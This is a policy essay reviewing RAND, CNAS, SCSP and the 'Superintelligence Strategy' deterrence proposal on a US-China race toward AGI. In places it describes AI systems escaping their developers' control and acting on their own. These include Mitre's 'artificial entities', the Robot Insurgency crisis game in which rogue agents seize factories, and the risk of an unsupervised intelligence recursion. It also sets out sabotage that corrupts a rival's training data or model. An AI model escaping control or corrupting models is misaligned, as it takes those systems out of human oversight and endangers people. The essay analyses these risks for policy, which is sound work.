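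AGI could also shift the balance of power gradually, as armed forces and economies put it to use. Mitre relies on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but Japan and the United States used them more effectively. Mitre expects AGI to affect some basic contests in warfare, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search for them. AI could help the searchers by picking a camouflaged missile launcher out of thousands of satellite images, or help the hiders by running a convincing fleet of decoys. Nobody knows yet which side AGI will favor, so a country could reach it first and still find that its most expensive weapons had become easier to destroy.

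Mitre's third problem concerns people who want to build a weapon of mass destruction, such as virulent malware, but don't know how. AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and its context to someone who couldn't follow a textbook. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to make a weapon is different from making one, but AI agents may eventually do some of the work.

Mitre calls the fourth problem "artificial entities". An AGI that programs well might escape its developers' system and act on its own across the internet. In the extreme, humans would lose control of it. Governments would then have to deal with something that is neither a state nor a terrorist group and has no territory to threaten.

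The last problem, instability, could occur even if AGI is never developed. Mitre argues that governments will act on what they believe about a rival's progress, and that a mistaken belief could lead to a military build-up or an attack. Seeking superiority might therefore cause the war it was meant to deter.

### Why a crash program does badly on this test

In his June talk Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. Several familiar policies would have this effect.

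| Policy | Eases | Worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Give industry and allies wide access to the best models | Systemic shifts, because more organizations learn to use AGI | Weapons in non-experts' hands, because more people can misuse or leak a model |
| Keep models and research secret | Weapons in non-experts' hands | Instability, because rivals assume the worst about what they can't see |
| Hold models back for safety testing | Artificial entities | Wonder weapons, if a rival doesn't wait |
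| Let AI agents defend networks on their own | Wonder weapons, above all in cyberspace | Artificial entities, because the agents need broad access and freedom to act |
| Exchange safety research with China | Artificial entities and instability | Wonder weapons, if the exchange helps China catch up |

A crash program of the kind that the U.S.-China Commission proposed in 2024 would help most with the first problem, because it would make the United States more likely to have a wonder weapon first if AGI yields one. It would do little about systemic shifts, because it would pay for inventing AGI but not for teaching the Army or the power companies to use it. Its effect on the problem of non-experts would depend on security. A well-guarded project could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but the Commission's recommendation did not mention guarding the laboratories.

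The program would probably worsen the problems of artificial entities and instability because, as Katzke and Futerman argued, a race leaves less time to work on control and gives rivals a reason to attack.

A hawk can fairly object that the five problems are not equally important. If a Chinese wonder weapon would end American independence, a policy that prevents it could be right even if it made the other four problems worse. Mitre assigns no probabilities or weights to the problems, so RAND's list does not settle this. But a supporter of the crash program still has to explain why the first problem outweighs the rest.

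### A hypothetical case from cryptography

To think through Mitre's first problem, suppose an American laboratory's unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the laboratory told only the U.S. government.

The discovery of such a weakness would come suddenly, as Mitre expects of a wonder weapon, and would affect systems that governments and companies rely on. A spy agency that turned the weakness into a working attack might read or forge messages its targets believed were safe.

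It is much less clear that the discovery would give America a decisive advantage. Another laboratory, perhaps a Chinese one, might find the same weakness on its own. Defenders who suspected a problem could also switch to different cryptography, which would make the secret less valuable.

Even breaking all of an enemy's codes mainly provides intelligence. Britain read much of Germany's Enigma traffic during the Second World War and still needed years of fighting and powerful allies to win. Reading a nuclear power's messages would not by itself stop it from retaliating.

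The example also involves two of Mitre's other problems. One is adoption, because the countries that replaced their old cryptography fastest would be the safest, whoever found the flaw. The other is instability caused by uncertainty. If Chinese officials heard that Washington had such a secret, they could not tell which algorithms it concerned or whether American spies were already using it.

### Whether the danger comes before AGI or after it

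RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked scholars how a race to AGI would affect international security. The resulting collection, by Kreps and colleagues, appeared in September 2025. Its contributors disagree about when the danger is greatest.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful may be coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, so they are likely to miscalculate. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because it would shorten this period and give both sides the same picture of the risks. AGI might then serve as "cognitive infrastructure" that helps governments predict events and understand one another.

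Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that speed is the danger because companies under competitive pressure already cut corners on safety and security. This may cause an embarrassing flaw in today's products, but it could cause a catastrophe with more capable systems. Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and to make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop.

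James Fearon thinks the main threat is that AGI would give many people dangerous capabilities. Small groups could use it to make biological or chemical weapons, or to turn a society against itself through mass propaganda. This threat is similar to Mitre's third problem, and winning the race would not protect a country from it. Fearon worries less about invasion. He expects countermeasures such as decoys to preserve nuclear deterrence, so he thinks even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

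Kreps's case for speed depends on transparency, which a race for national security would tend to destroy. Aschenbrenner wanted the American project kept secret, and China has no more reason than the United States to publish its progress. Kreps also assumes that everyone will recognize AGI when it arrives. Experts do not agree on a threshold, so uncertainty could continue long after a laboratory announced that it had reached AGI.

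### What players did in RAND's crisis games

RAND has tested how officials might handle such an announcement. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which grew out of the 2023 initiative, has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders and foreign partners. In the standard two-hour version, 10 to 16 players, often in the roles of the president's senior security advisers, discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend what the president should do. Halfway through, they learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse.

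*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government help.

Players had to decide whether either claim was believable, and they wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to help American developers in ways that could destabilize relations with China, and wanted to move faster than normal government procedures allow. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players drew opposite recommendations from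 the same facts, depending on what they already believed about AGI. The game also counts against Kreps's hope that AGI's arrival would resolve the uncertainty, because the company's announcement gave players another claim to check.

The second game, Robot Insurgency, began with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In the scenario, the attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the game, held in the spring of 2025, in a companion *Infinite Potential* report. They report that 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, many of them from RAND.

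Players found that their best responses to the possible culprits conflicted. If China had carried out the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had escaped its developers' control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks around the world. A week later in the game, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were now taking over factories. Those who had prepared to confront China would have antagonized the country whose help they needed most.

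In every run, players wanted a private channel to Beijing already in place when the crisis began. They also looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was to blame, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. They had few good ideas for fighting the rogue agents themselves, and some suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

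These games are evidence of how officials in Washington would think, but they don't show how likely either crisis is, since RAND wrote the rogue agents into the story. Participants with government experience had the same disagreements about AGI that appear in the published essays, and in Robot Insurgency they had trouble telling a Chinese attack from a loss of control over AI.

### More than one race

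Colin Kahl, who was undersecretary of defense for policy under Biden, joined Mitre in July 2025 to argue that Washington was paying too much attention to AGI. Their article, *The Real AI Race*, appeared in Foreign Affairs. In a summary for RAND's newsletter, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they count five races with China:

- **Innovation.** This is the race to AGI, in which America has a narrow lead. China's best models are only months behind, and it is catching up through its own research and through theft.
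- **National security.** Both countries are trying to put AI to work in their armed forces and spy agencies. Slow purchasing holds the Pentagon back, while China can order its companies to cooperate.
- **The economy.** American companies excel in software, but China leads the world in installing industrial robots.
- **Global infrastructure.** Each country wants others to build on its chips, data centers and standards, and China is courting poorer countries that American investors neglect.
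- **The race to the bottom.** Competition tempts both sides to cut corners on safety, so the aim is to avoid running this one.

Kahl and Mitre think that the first-mover advantage in AGI may not be decisive, because the most capable models soon become widely available. The country that uses them best would then win. They warn that America could reach the frontier first and still lose the larger contest. The White House partly shared this view. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its technology, a goal that does not require AGI.

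The strongest objection to Kahl and Mitre's argument is that the first country to get AGI might use it to win the other races too. A system that can do nearly any mental work could redesign factories, rewrite the Pentagon's software and train the staff, so the country that had it first might also adopt it fastest. Aschenbrenner expected something like this. Kahl and Mitre would have to answer that adoption depends on things AGI does not control, such as laws, budgets, machinery and officials who resist change. By the end of 2026 that answer looked sound for existing systems, since AI's abilities had grown much faster than its use in most workplaces, but it is still unclear whether it would hold for AGI.

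Kahl went further in January 2026 in *The Myth of the AI Race*, also in Foreign Affairs, writing that neither country could achieve true dominance. An edge in models does not automatically bring an edge in robots or weapons, so Washington and Beijing might each lead in different parts of AI. On this view, the competition is poorly described as a race with one finish line and one winner.

### What RAND's researchers conclude about racing

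None of this means that RAND opposes racing. Kahl and Mitre want to keep the American lead through strict export controls, tighter security at laboratories, and more power plants and computing capacity. They also want narrow cooperation with China on safety. In a video of his testimony, Mitre said the government should understand what the technology can do, experiment with military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and prepare plans for surprises such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. He neither called for a crash program nor ruled one out. Searching for a wonder weapon could add to the instability he warned about, since a rival that learned of the search would have reason to start its own.

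Other work for RAND leans toward restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse in Root's model, although repetition often helps rivals cooperate because each can punish cheating in the next round. Wonder weapons and the option of striking first also make it worse. The prospects for cooperation improve only when he adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems, which could give the two countries a reason to work together against proliferation.

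In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Another paper, described in RAND's newsletter, concludes that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both countries better placed, but that cooperating will require deliberate diplomacy. RAND researchers have also examined deterrence by sabotage, preventive attack and emergencies in which people lose control of AI.

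### How CNAS compares

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, addresses a narrower question than RAND does. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific program, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. He does not assume that AGI automatically leads to dominance. Like Kahl, and like Mitre in his second problem, he thinks a country has to convert a technical lead into power.

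| | RAND's five problems | CNAS framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How could AGI endanger American security? | How could AGI change the balance between America and China? |
| Who is involved | States, companies, terrorists and AI systems themselves | Two governments |
| Does AGI bring dominance? | Possibly, through a wonder weapon | Not automatically |
| If China is about to get there first | Have a plan ready | Weigh diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and military strikes |

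The narrower question makes it easier to see what each government might do, but a terrorist coached by AI or an AI system that no one controls is harder to fit into a contest between two governments. Another CNAS report, *Red Lines* by Daniel Remler, fills part of this gap. According to CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026), Remler measures how dangerous Chinese models are in absolute terms, because he thinks officials cannot respond well if they look only at who is ahead.

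The two approaches differ most over what to do if China is about to win. Stokes thought the United States led by a matter of months and that China could overtake it with a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. Mitre had asked for contingency plans in general, while Stokes named specific ones, including stealing Chinese AGI technology, which he considered justified by China's record of stealing American secrets. He admitted that American intelligence agencies had not been organized to steal technology in decades.

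He also wanted the government to study military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including strikes before the system was finished. The news site Futurism covered this under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). The headline is accurate, but Stokes recommended studying whether such strikes were feasible, which facilities they would have to hit and what intelligence would justify them. He listed general war among the risks. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, said that striking data centers over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness".

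The proposal is hard to reconcile with the framework behind it. If AGI does not bring dominance automatically, America would have time to respond after China reached it, and a strike that risked nuclear war would rarely be worth it. Stokes could reply that officials should study even options they expect to reject, because they might have only weeks to decide. But he made the recommendation in public, and Chinese officials may respond by hiding or dispersing their data centers, which would make it harder for American intelligence to judge how close China was to AGI.

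## 2021–2026: Eric Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project turn toward deterrence

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Eric Schmidt founded and chairs, advised Donald Trump's transition team to develop options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned against the United States. CNAS later also suggested preparing attacks on a rival's AGI. SCSP's memo called for several American programs modeled on the Manhattan Project as well. Two months after the memo, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI and proposed deterring any bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

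### A commission turns into an institute

Schmidt had already led the government's largest study of the subject as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Former Pentagon official Robert Work was vice chair. At the front of the commission's final report in March 2021, they wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Its second part was titled "Winning the Technology Competition". The commissioners wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, but they did not ask for a program to build AGI.

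They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but they wanted Washington to affirm that only people could authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Biden obtained a version of that commitment from Xi in Lima three years later.

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt launched SCSP the same month. AI Today (2025) credits the idea to Henry Kissinger, who had led a similar project for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s. Schmidt endowed the institute, and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, became its chief executive. SCSP's *Who We Are* lists at least 11 other people who had worked for the commission. SCSP also kept the commission's aim, and its website describes its purpose as making sure that America can "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030".

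### 2023: Keep the lead, avoid an arms race

"Competition is SCSP's organizing principle," Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote in the preface to SCSP's *Generative AI* (September 2023). They wanted a "commanding lead" in all of AI. SCSP asked the government to give researchers more data and computing power, pay for "audacious moonshots", and use AI to strengthen America's "military overmatch" against China. It thought AGI was coming into view and that America should be ready to lead in it.

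SCSP also aimed to avoid "a destabilizing AI arms race". It wanted countries to talk and to agree on rules for AI weapons, backed by enforceable consequences. For the gravest risks, it wanted the State Department to design several layers of international bodies and dialogues. Kissinger and Allison published a similar proposal a month later.

SCSP did not explain how the United States could pursue overmatch without starting the arms race it hoped to avoid. When the two goals conflicted, SCSP leaned toward speed, warning that the country must not be "paralyzed by a desire to eliminate every risk".

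### January 2025: Several Manhattan Projects at once

SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), the memo to the transition team, went further than the U.S.-China Commission, which had asked for one program two months earlier. The memo called for several parallel programs under a six-month steering committee modeled on the body that started American work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940. One program would build an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. A national infrastructure bank would lend money for the power plants and data centers.

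The memo uses "AGI" loosely. SCSP borrowed a scale from Google DeepMind researchers that divides AGI into levels, the lowest of which already included the chatbots of 2023. SCSP expected the next level within the year, but that level is far short of a system that outperforms people at everything.

Unlike the Commission, SCSP addressed theft. It asked for mandatory cybersecurity standards, stricter research security at laboratories and universities, and export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. It also wanted the agencies that try to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons to cover AGI.

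None of the memo's recommendations deals directly with AI escaping its operators' control. The memo uses "safe and controllable" only to describe the AGI that a state-backed institute in Beijing hopes to build. SCSP recommended international cooperation on AGI security, including joint research and shared norms, but the memo omits the 2023 goal of avoiding an arms race. It closes with the prospect of American "dominance for the next century".

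SCSP justified running several programs partly by cost, arguing that AGI is "not a pure hardware game" and that the country could afford more than one attempt. Schmidt's later remarks make this doubtful. In May 2026 he said that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion and that the real limit on AI was cash, according to Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a transcript of his talk at SCSP's annual AI expo.

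### March 2025: The chairman objects

Schmidt and his co-authors wrote that a Manhattan Project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). Nolan connected this criticism to the U.S.-China Commission's proposal. The criticism applies just as well to the memo from Schmidt's own institute, but the memo is unsigned, so he may never have agreed with all of it.

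SCSP wanted the president to be able to attack a weaponized foreign AGI, and it treated sabotage of American AGI as a security problem to prevent. Schmidt and his co-authors expected sabotage earlier, as soon as any country, including the United States, tried to dominate. The new part of Schmidt's position was accepting that the United States would be vulnerable to sabotage.

Much of the rest was familiar. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece making the same case, combined deterrence with tighter chip controls and efforts to stay competitive, including making supply chains less dependent on Taiwan.

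| | Build faster | Keep technology from rivals | Deter or attack | Restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, March 2021 | More money for research and chip plants | Controls on chip-making machines | Military strength in general | Human control of nuclear launch |
| SCSP report, September 2023 | Moonshots; data and compute for researchers | Stay ahead technologically | Military strength in general | Talks and rules to avoid an arms race |
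| SCSP memo, January 2025 | Several Manhattan-style programs | Controls on code, designs and data | Options to attack weaponized AGI | Shared norms on AGI security |
| Schmidt and co-authors, March 2025 | Stronger supply chains, but no Manhattan Project | Track chips like uranium | Sabotage any bid for dominance | Forgo such a bid |

SCSP never changed its aim of winning, but it added an offensive option, and between 2023 and 2025 it placed less emphasis on restraint. Schmidt himself moved further by giving up on winning outright, at least on superintelligence. But he has kept one part of the January memo. In his May 2026 talk, he welcomed the military's plans for classified data centers and said that America would not be safe until its government had a very powerful one of its own. He presumably sees a difference between a government owning computing power and seeking dominance, though Beijing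 might not see it that way.

### Warnings about a fixation on AGI

Fortune (2025) reported that at SCSP's expo in June 2025, Schmidt described a rival about six months behind the United States in advanced AI. In his scenario, if the leader's AI starts to improve itself, the rival can never catch up, so it may decide to bomb the leader's data centers first. He had described the same scenario in a TED talk that spring.

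In an August 2025 New York Times essay, Schmidt and Selina Xu, a researcher in his office, argued that nobody knew how soon AGI would come, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it could leave America behind China, which was more interested in using the AI it already had. He repeated the point in September. According to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025), he thought chip controls had slowed China's pursuit of AGI, while its companies excelled at practical applications and gave away models that the rest of the world could adopt.

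This is close to Kahl and Mitre's view that adoption matters more than invention. It is harder to reconcile with Schmidt's bombing scenario, in which the first country to reach self-improving AI wins everything and a lead in factory robots counts for little. The two positions are consistent only if self-improvement is still some way off, which was less clear by March 2026. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt discussed what he calls the "San Francisco consensus", the view that AI will begin improving itself within a few years.

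Schmidt's estimates of China's position have also shifted back and forth. In CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, an undated interview about a new book, probably from late 2024, he said he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind: "It looks like they've caught up or they're very close behind." By his own later account, he thought in spring 2025 that the gap was one to two years. Chang's *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins* reports that he warned at Harvard in December 2025 that China might fall behind for lack of capital. Five months later he put the gap at less than six months.

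Some of this reflects real changes, since Chinese companies released strong models in between. But he revised his estimate repeatedly despite having better access than most people to American laboratories and Chinese experts. A government deciding whether a rival was close enough to superintelligence to justify sabotage would face the same problem with far more at stake.

### May 2026: Six months behind, and open

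Schmidt gave the six-month figure at SCSP's 2026 expo, a few days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model. He said the chip controls he had helped promote appeared to have worked but were "largely beginning to not work", because Chinese engineers had found software that made up for slower chips. He liked having real competitors but disliked China's effort to spread its technology worldwide as open source, "which means it's largely uncontrolled and not controlled in any way by us".

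Schmidt makes two complaints in that sentence, one about safety and one about influence. If a company keeps its model private, the police can contact the company, but anyone can download an open-weight model and add dangerous abilities, and Schmidt feared that a lone terrorist would do so. Open models are also cheap, so most of the world may end up using Chinese ones, trained on values he does not share. He was enthusiastic about American open models as an answer, and in January 2025 he had called for the United States to invest in them. But a terrorist could alter an American open model just as easily, so his remedy addresses only the complaint about influence.

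When a clip of the talk became a trending topic in China in June, the Chinese technology site IT之家 mentioned American control in its headline. Its article, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), left out Schmidt's worry about terrorists, so his remarks must have looked to Chinese readers like a simple complaint that America was losing control.

The moderator, former journalist Thom Shanker, pointed out that nobody can count a rival's AI as the superpowers once counted missiles, and asked what that did to deterrence. Schmidt had co-written the best-known paper on this subject, but in the version published as CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he talked about planning, prediction and the shortage of training data for military drones, and never mentioned sabotage. His wandering answer suggests that deterring superintelligence was not what he most wanted a national security audience to hear about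 that week, though it doesn't prove that he has dropped the idea. His six-month figure also put China roughly where the rival stood in his 2025 doomsday scenario, but he did not make the connection.

He was more direct about talks. He imagined about ten powerful models in the world and asked whether their makers could agree on limits. He worried that one side would break the agreement by secretly building something better, and he compared the problem to OPEC, whose members often pump more oil than they have promised. He said countries did not yet have a language for handling this. He still called it "very welcome" that the Trump administration wanted to start, and noted that the unofficial dialogue Kissinger had begun with China was continuing.

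### Rasser's middle course

Martijn Rasser, SCSP's vice president for technology leadership and a former CIA officer, has come closer than the January memo did to proposing restraint on American AI. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) responded to an order from Washington that led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days in June 2026. Rasser did not object to the government acting on a security risk, but he complained that it had no trusted way to check whether the risk was real and no tool milder than an emergency export control, which may not apply to foreigners who use a model on American servers.

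Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of the most advanced models, with new emergency powers it can use in proportion to the problem. Allied governments might eventually recognize one another's reviews. One objection is that companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture, because the June order followed an unvalidated report from another company, Amazon. He has a point, but lobbyists would also have a permanent agency to target, so much depends on the safeguards in the law.

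Some hawks could support this plan because the agency would judge particular models without capping how capable AI may become, and a predictable review might let companies move faster than they can under the threat of a sudden ban. The plan would still give the government a legal way to hold back an American model on safety grounds, which SCSP had not asked for in January 2025. Rasser wrote the *War on the Rocks* article under his own name, so it gives the view of a senior SCSP staff member and does not commit the institute.

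### Schmidt's investments

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the national commission. It found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. Critics nonetheless objected that he was advising the government to spend more on an industry in which he was investing.

Schmidt's business interests have grown since. He told the 2026 expo audience that he had a company in Ukraine and had started a data center business, and he has run the rocket maker Relativity Space since March 2025. In the same talk he urged the Pentagon to shift money from tanks and artillery to drones, and said that people underestimate AI. Acting on either view would help businesses like his. He disclosed the first two ventures himself, and said that all the money he made from Google would eventually go to science. These statements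 address the suspicion that he is greedy better than the suspicion that he overrates drones because he builds them.

The charge is weaker against his position on AGI. He opposed a crash program that would probably have sent public money to the kinds of companies he invests in. A data center owner would also have little financial reason to promote a doctrine that makes data centers legitimate targets. Rasser's article deserves a similar check, because Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic. Rasser wrote that the agency should not assume Anthropic's claims are correct, and that Anthropic's competitors should face the same review.

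## March 2025: Deterring a bid for AI dominance by threat of sabotage

Schmidt's turn toward deterrence rests on *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published in March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and has worked for the Pentagon. The three agree with the hawks that a country with sole possession of superintelligence could dominate all the others. They conclude that no great power would let a rival build it unopposed, so a government that tries to win the race should expect other countries to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

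### The case against a Manhattan Project

Supporters of an American crash program often imagine moving the best researchers to a guarded desert compound with an enormous data center. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would easily find such a compound.

The data center would also be easy to damage, because no existing defense can protect an above-ground site from hypersonic missiles. The government could bury it, but the paper estimates that construction would then take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer and replacing its chips would be difficult underground. Rivals would also have years to tamper with the site before it began operating.

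The project would also provoke China, for much the same reason Katzke and Futerman had given two months earlier. China's leaders would believe their survival was at stake whether America controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman wanted an agreement not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues thought fear of sabotage could restrain states even before any agreement.

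These objections apply no matter who owns the project. A private laboratory with a large enough data center would be just as exposed, and China would have little reason to care whether the Pentagon or a company was about to build superintelligence. The argument therefore also counts against the race American companies are already running.

### The other two parts of the strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with competitiveness and with nonproliferation, which is aimed at terrorists and rogue states. Exporters of advanced chips would need licenses, officials would check that the chips stayed at their declared locations, and a chip could stop working if moved to an unauthorized country. AI companies would guard their models' weights and train the models to refuse to help with weapons. The United States and China could cooperate on nonproliferation, since neither wants terrorists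 to have biological weapons.

Competitiveness assumes that ordinary rivalry continues. The United States would make more of its advanced chips at home in case China attacked Taiwan, secure its supply of drones, and write laws to govern AI agents. A government could do all this and also try to have the best commercial and military AI, as long as it did not try to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

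### From espionage to missiles

A government can only sabotage a project it knows about. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the easy part, because security at most AI companies is so weak that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program, would let a spy agency watch them. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building and where.
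2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the finished system disappoints. Training often goes wrong without any help, which gives them cover. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. The military strikes the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
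5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the escalation ladder needs upkeep to stay safe. As with the Cold War limits on missile defenses, the aim is to keep both sides vulnerable and therefore cautious. They want governments to explain the steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They also propose developing better cyber weapons, which would make missiles less necessary, and having companies build large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

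*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that rivals open their data centers to inspection, so that a government doesn't attack one that only runs a chatbot. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting. They could read a company's code on site and report only whether the company was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

### Both a forecast and a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description of the world and advice. They write in the abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, and in a later chapter they explain how governments should maintain it. On its page promoting the paper, the Center for AI Safety writes that policymakers "must put this strategy into action."

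In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who worked at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found this confusing and assessed MAIM only as a forecast. In a reply under their essay, a defender of the paper conceded that it could have been clearer. The defender said the paper forecasts that states can cripple each other's largest AI projects and have reason to do so, and recommends keeping those projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

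The weak point of MAIM as a forecast is the claim that it already exists. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage intended to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* more cautiously suggests that such a regime "may be a default" and that governments could build up the surveillance and sabotage it requires.

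In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimated how likely the forecast was to hold if America led and China threatened sabotage. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then act, and a 60 percent chance that America would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent, which is low for a forecast that supposedly describes the world already but high enough for a government to plan for.

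*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) is more dismissive and treats the paper as an example of hype from people in the AI industry.

### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, played down the comparison in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to the first round of critics. They wrote that MAD threatens revenge for an attack, while MAIM threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear program. The Iranian comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran could not respond with nuclear missiles,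 while both China and the United States can.

A threat to wreck a project still has to meet some of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | What MAIM needs |
|---|---|---|
| An observable trigger | A missile launch, which satellites detect within minutes | A visible sign that a rival is close to superintelligence |
| A credible threat | Enough weapons survive a first strike to hit back | Sabotage that a government can carry out and would dare to |
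| An effect that lasts | Destroyed cities | Damage that the rival can't quickly repair |
| A way to stop | Don't launch | Slow down, and prove it |

### An observable trigger

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter what they call an "intelligence recursion", an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve AI without human researchers. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one. It is also a likely way to lose control of AI, because people would barely supervise the work.

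Wildeford and Delaney object that nobody can point to the moment when a bid for AI dominance begins. A country could use "salami slicing", advancing in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that any model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. Developers often find ways to improve a model after training it. They can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government relying on spies would know even less.

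The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that surveillance could miss important progress, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, and his center funds it.) Arnold thinks MAIM depends too heavily on tracking chips, computing power and data centers, which are relatively easy to count. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are harder to observe. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American officials for this reason. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might sabotage a harmless project. It might also overlook a new algorithm until it was too late to respond. Each side would have reason to feed the other false information, which would make both mistakes more likely.

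On March 13, 2025, RAND published its response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The paper warned that the two countries would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a passage that Mazarr quotes in his later essay on stability.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but think a huge number of AIs engineering their own successors is specific enough. Abecassis had suggested that such a recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, which would leave time to act.

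They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line is. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, so the only doubt is how America would respond, whereas a rival may not know that an intelligence recursion has happened.

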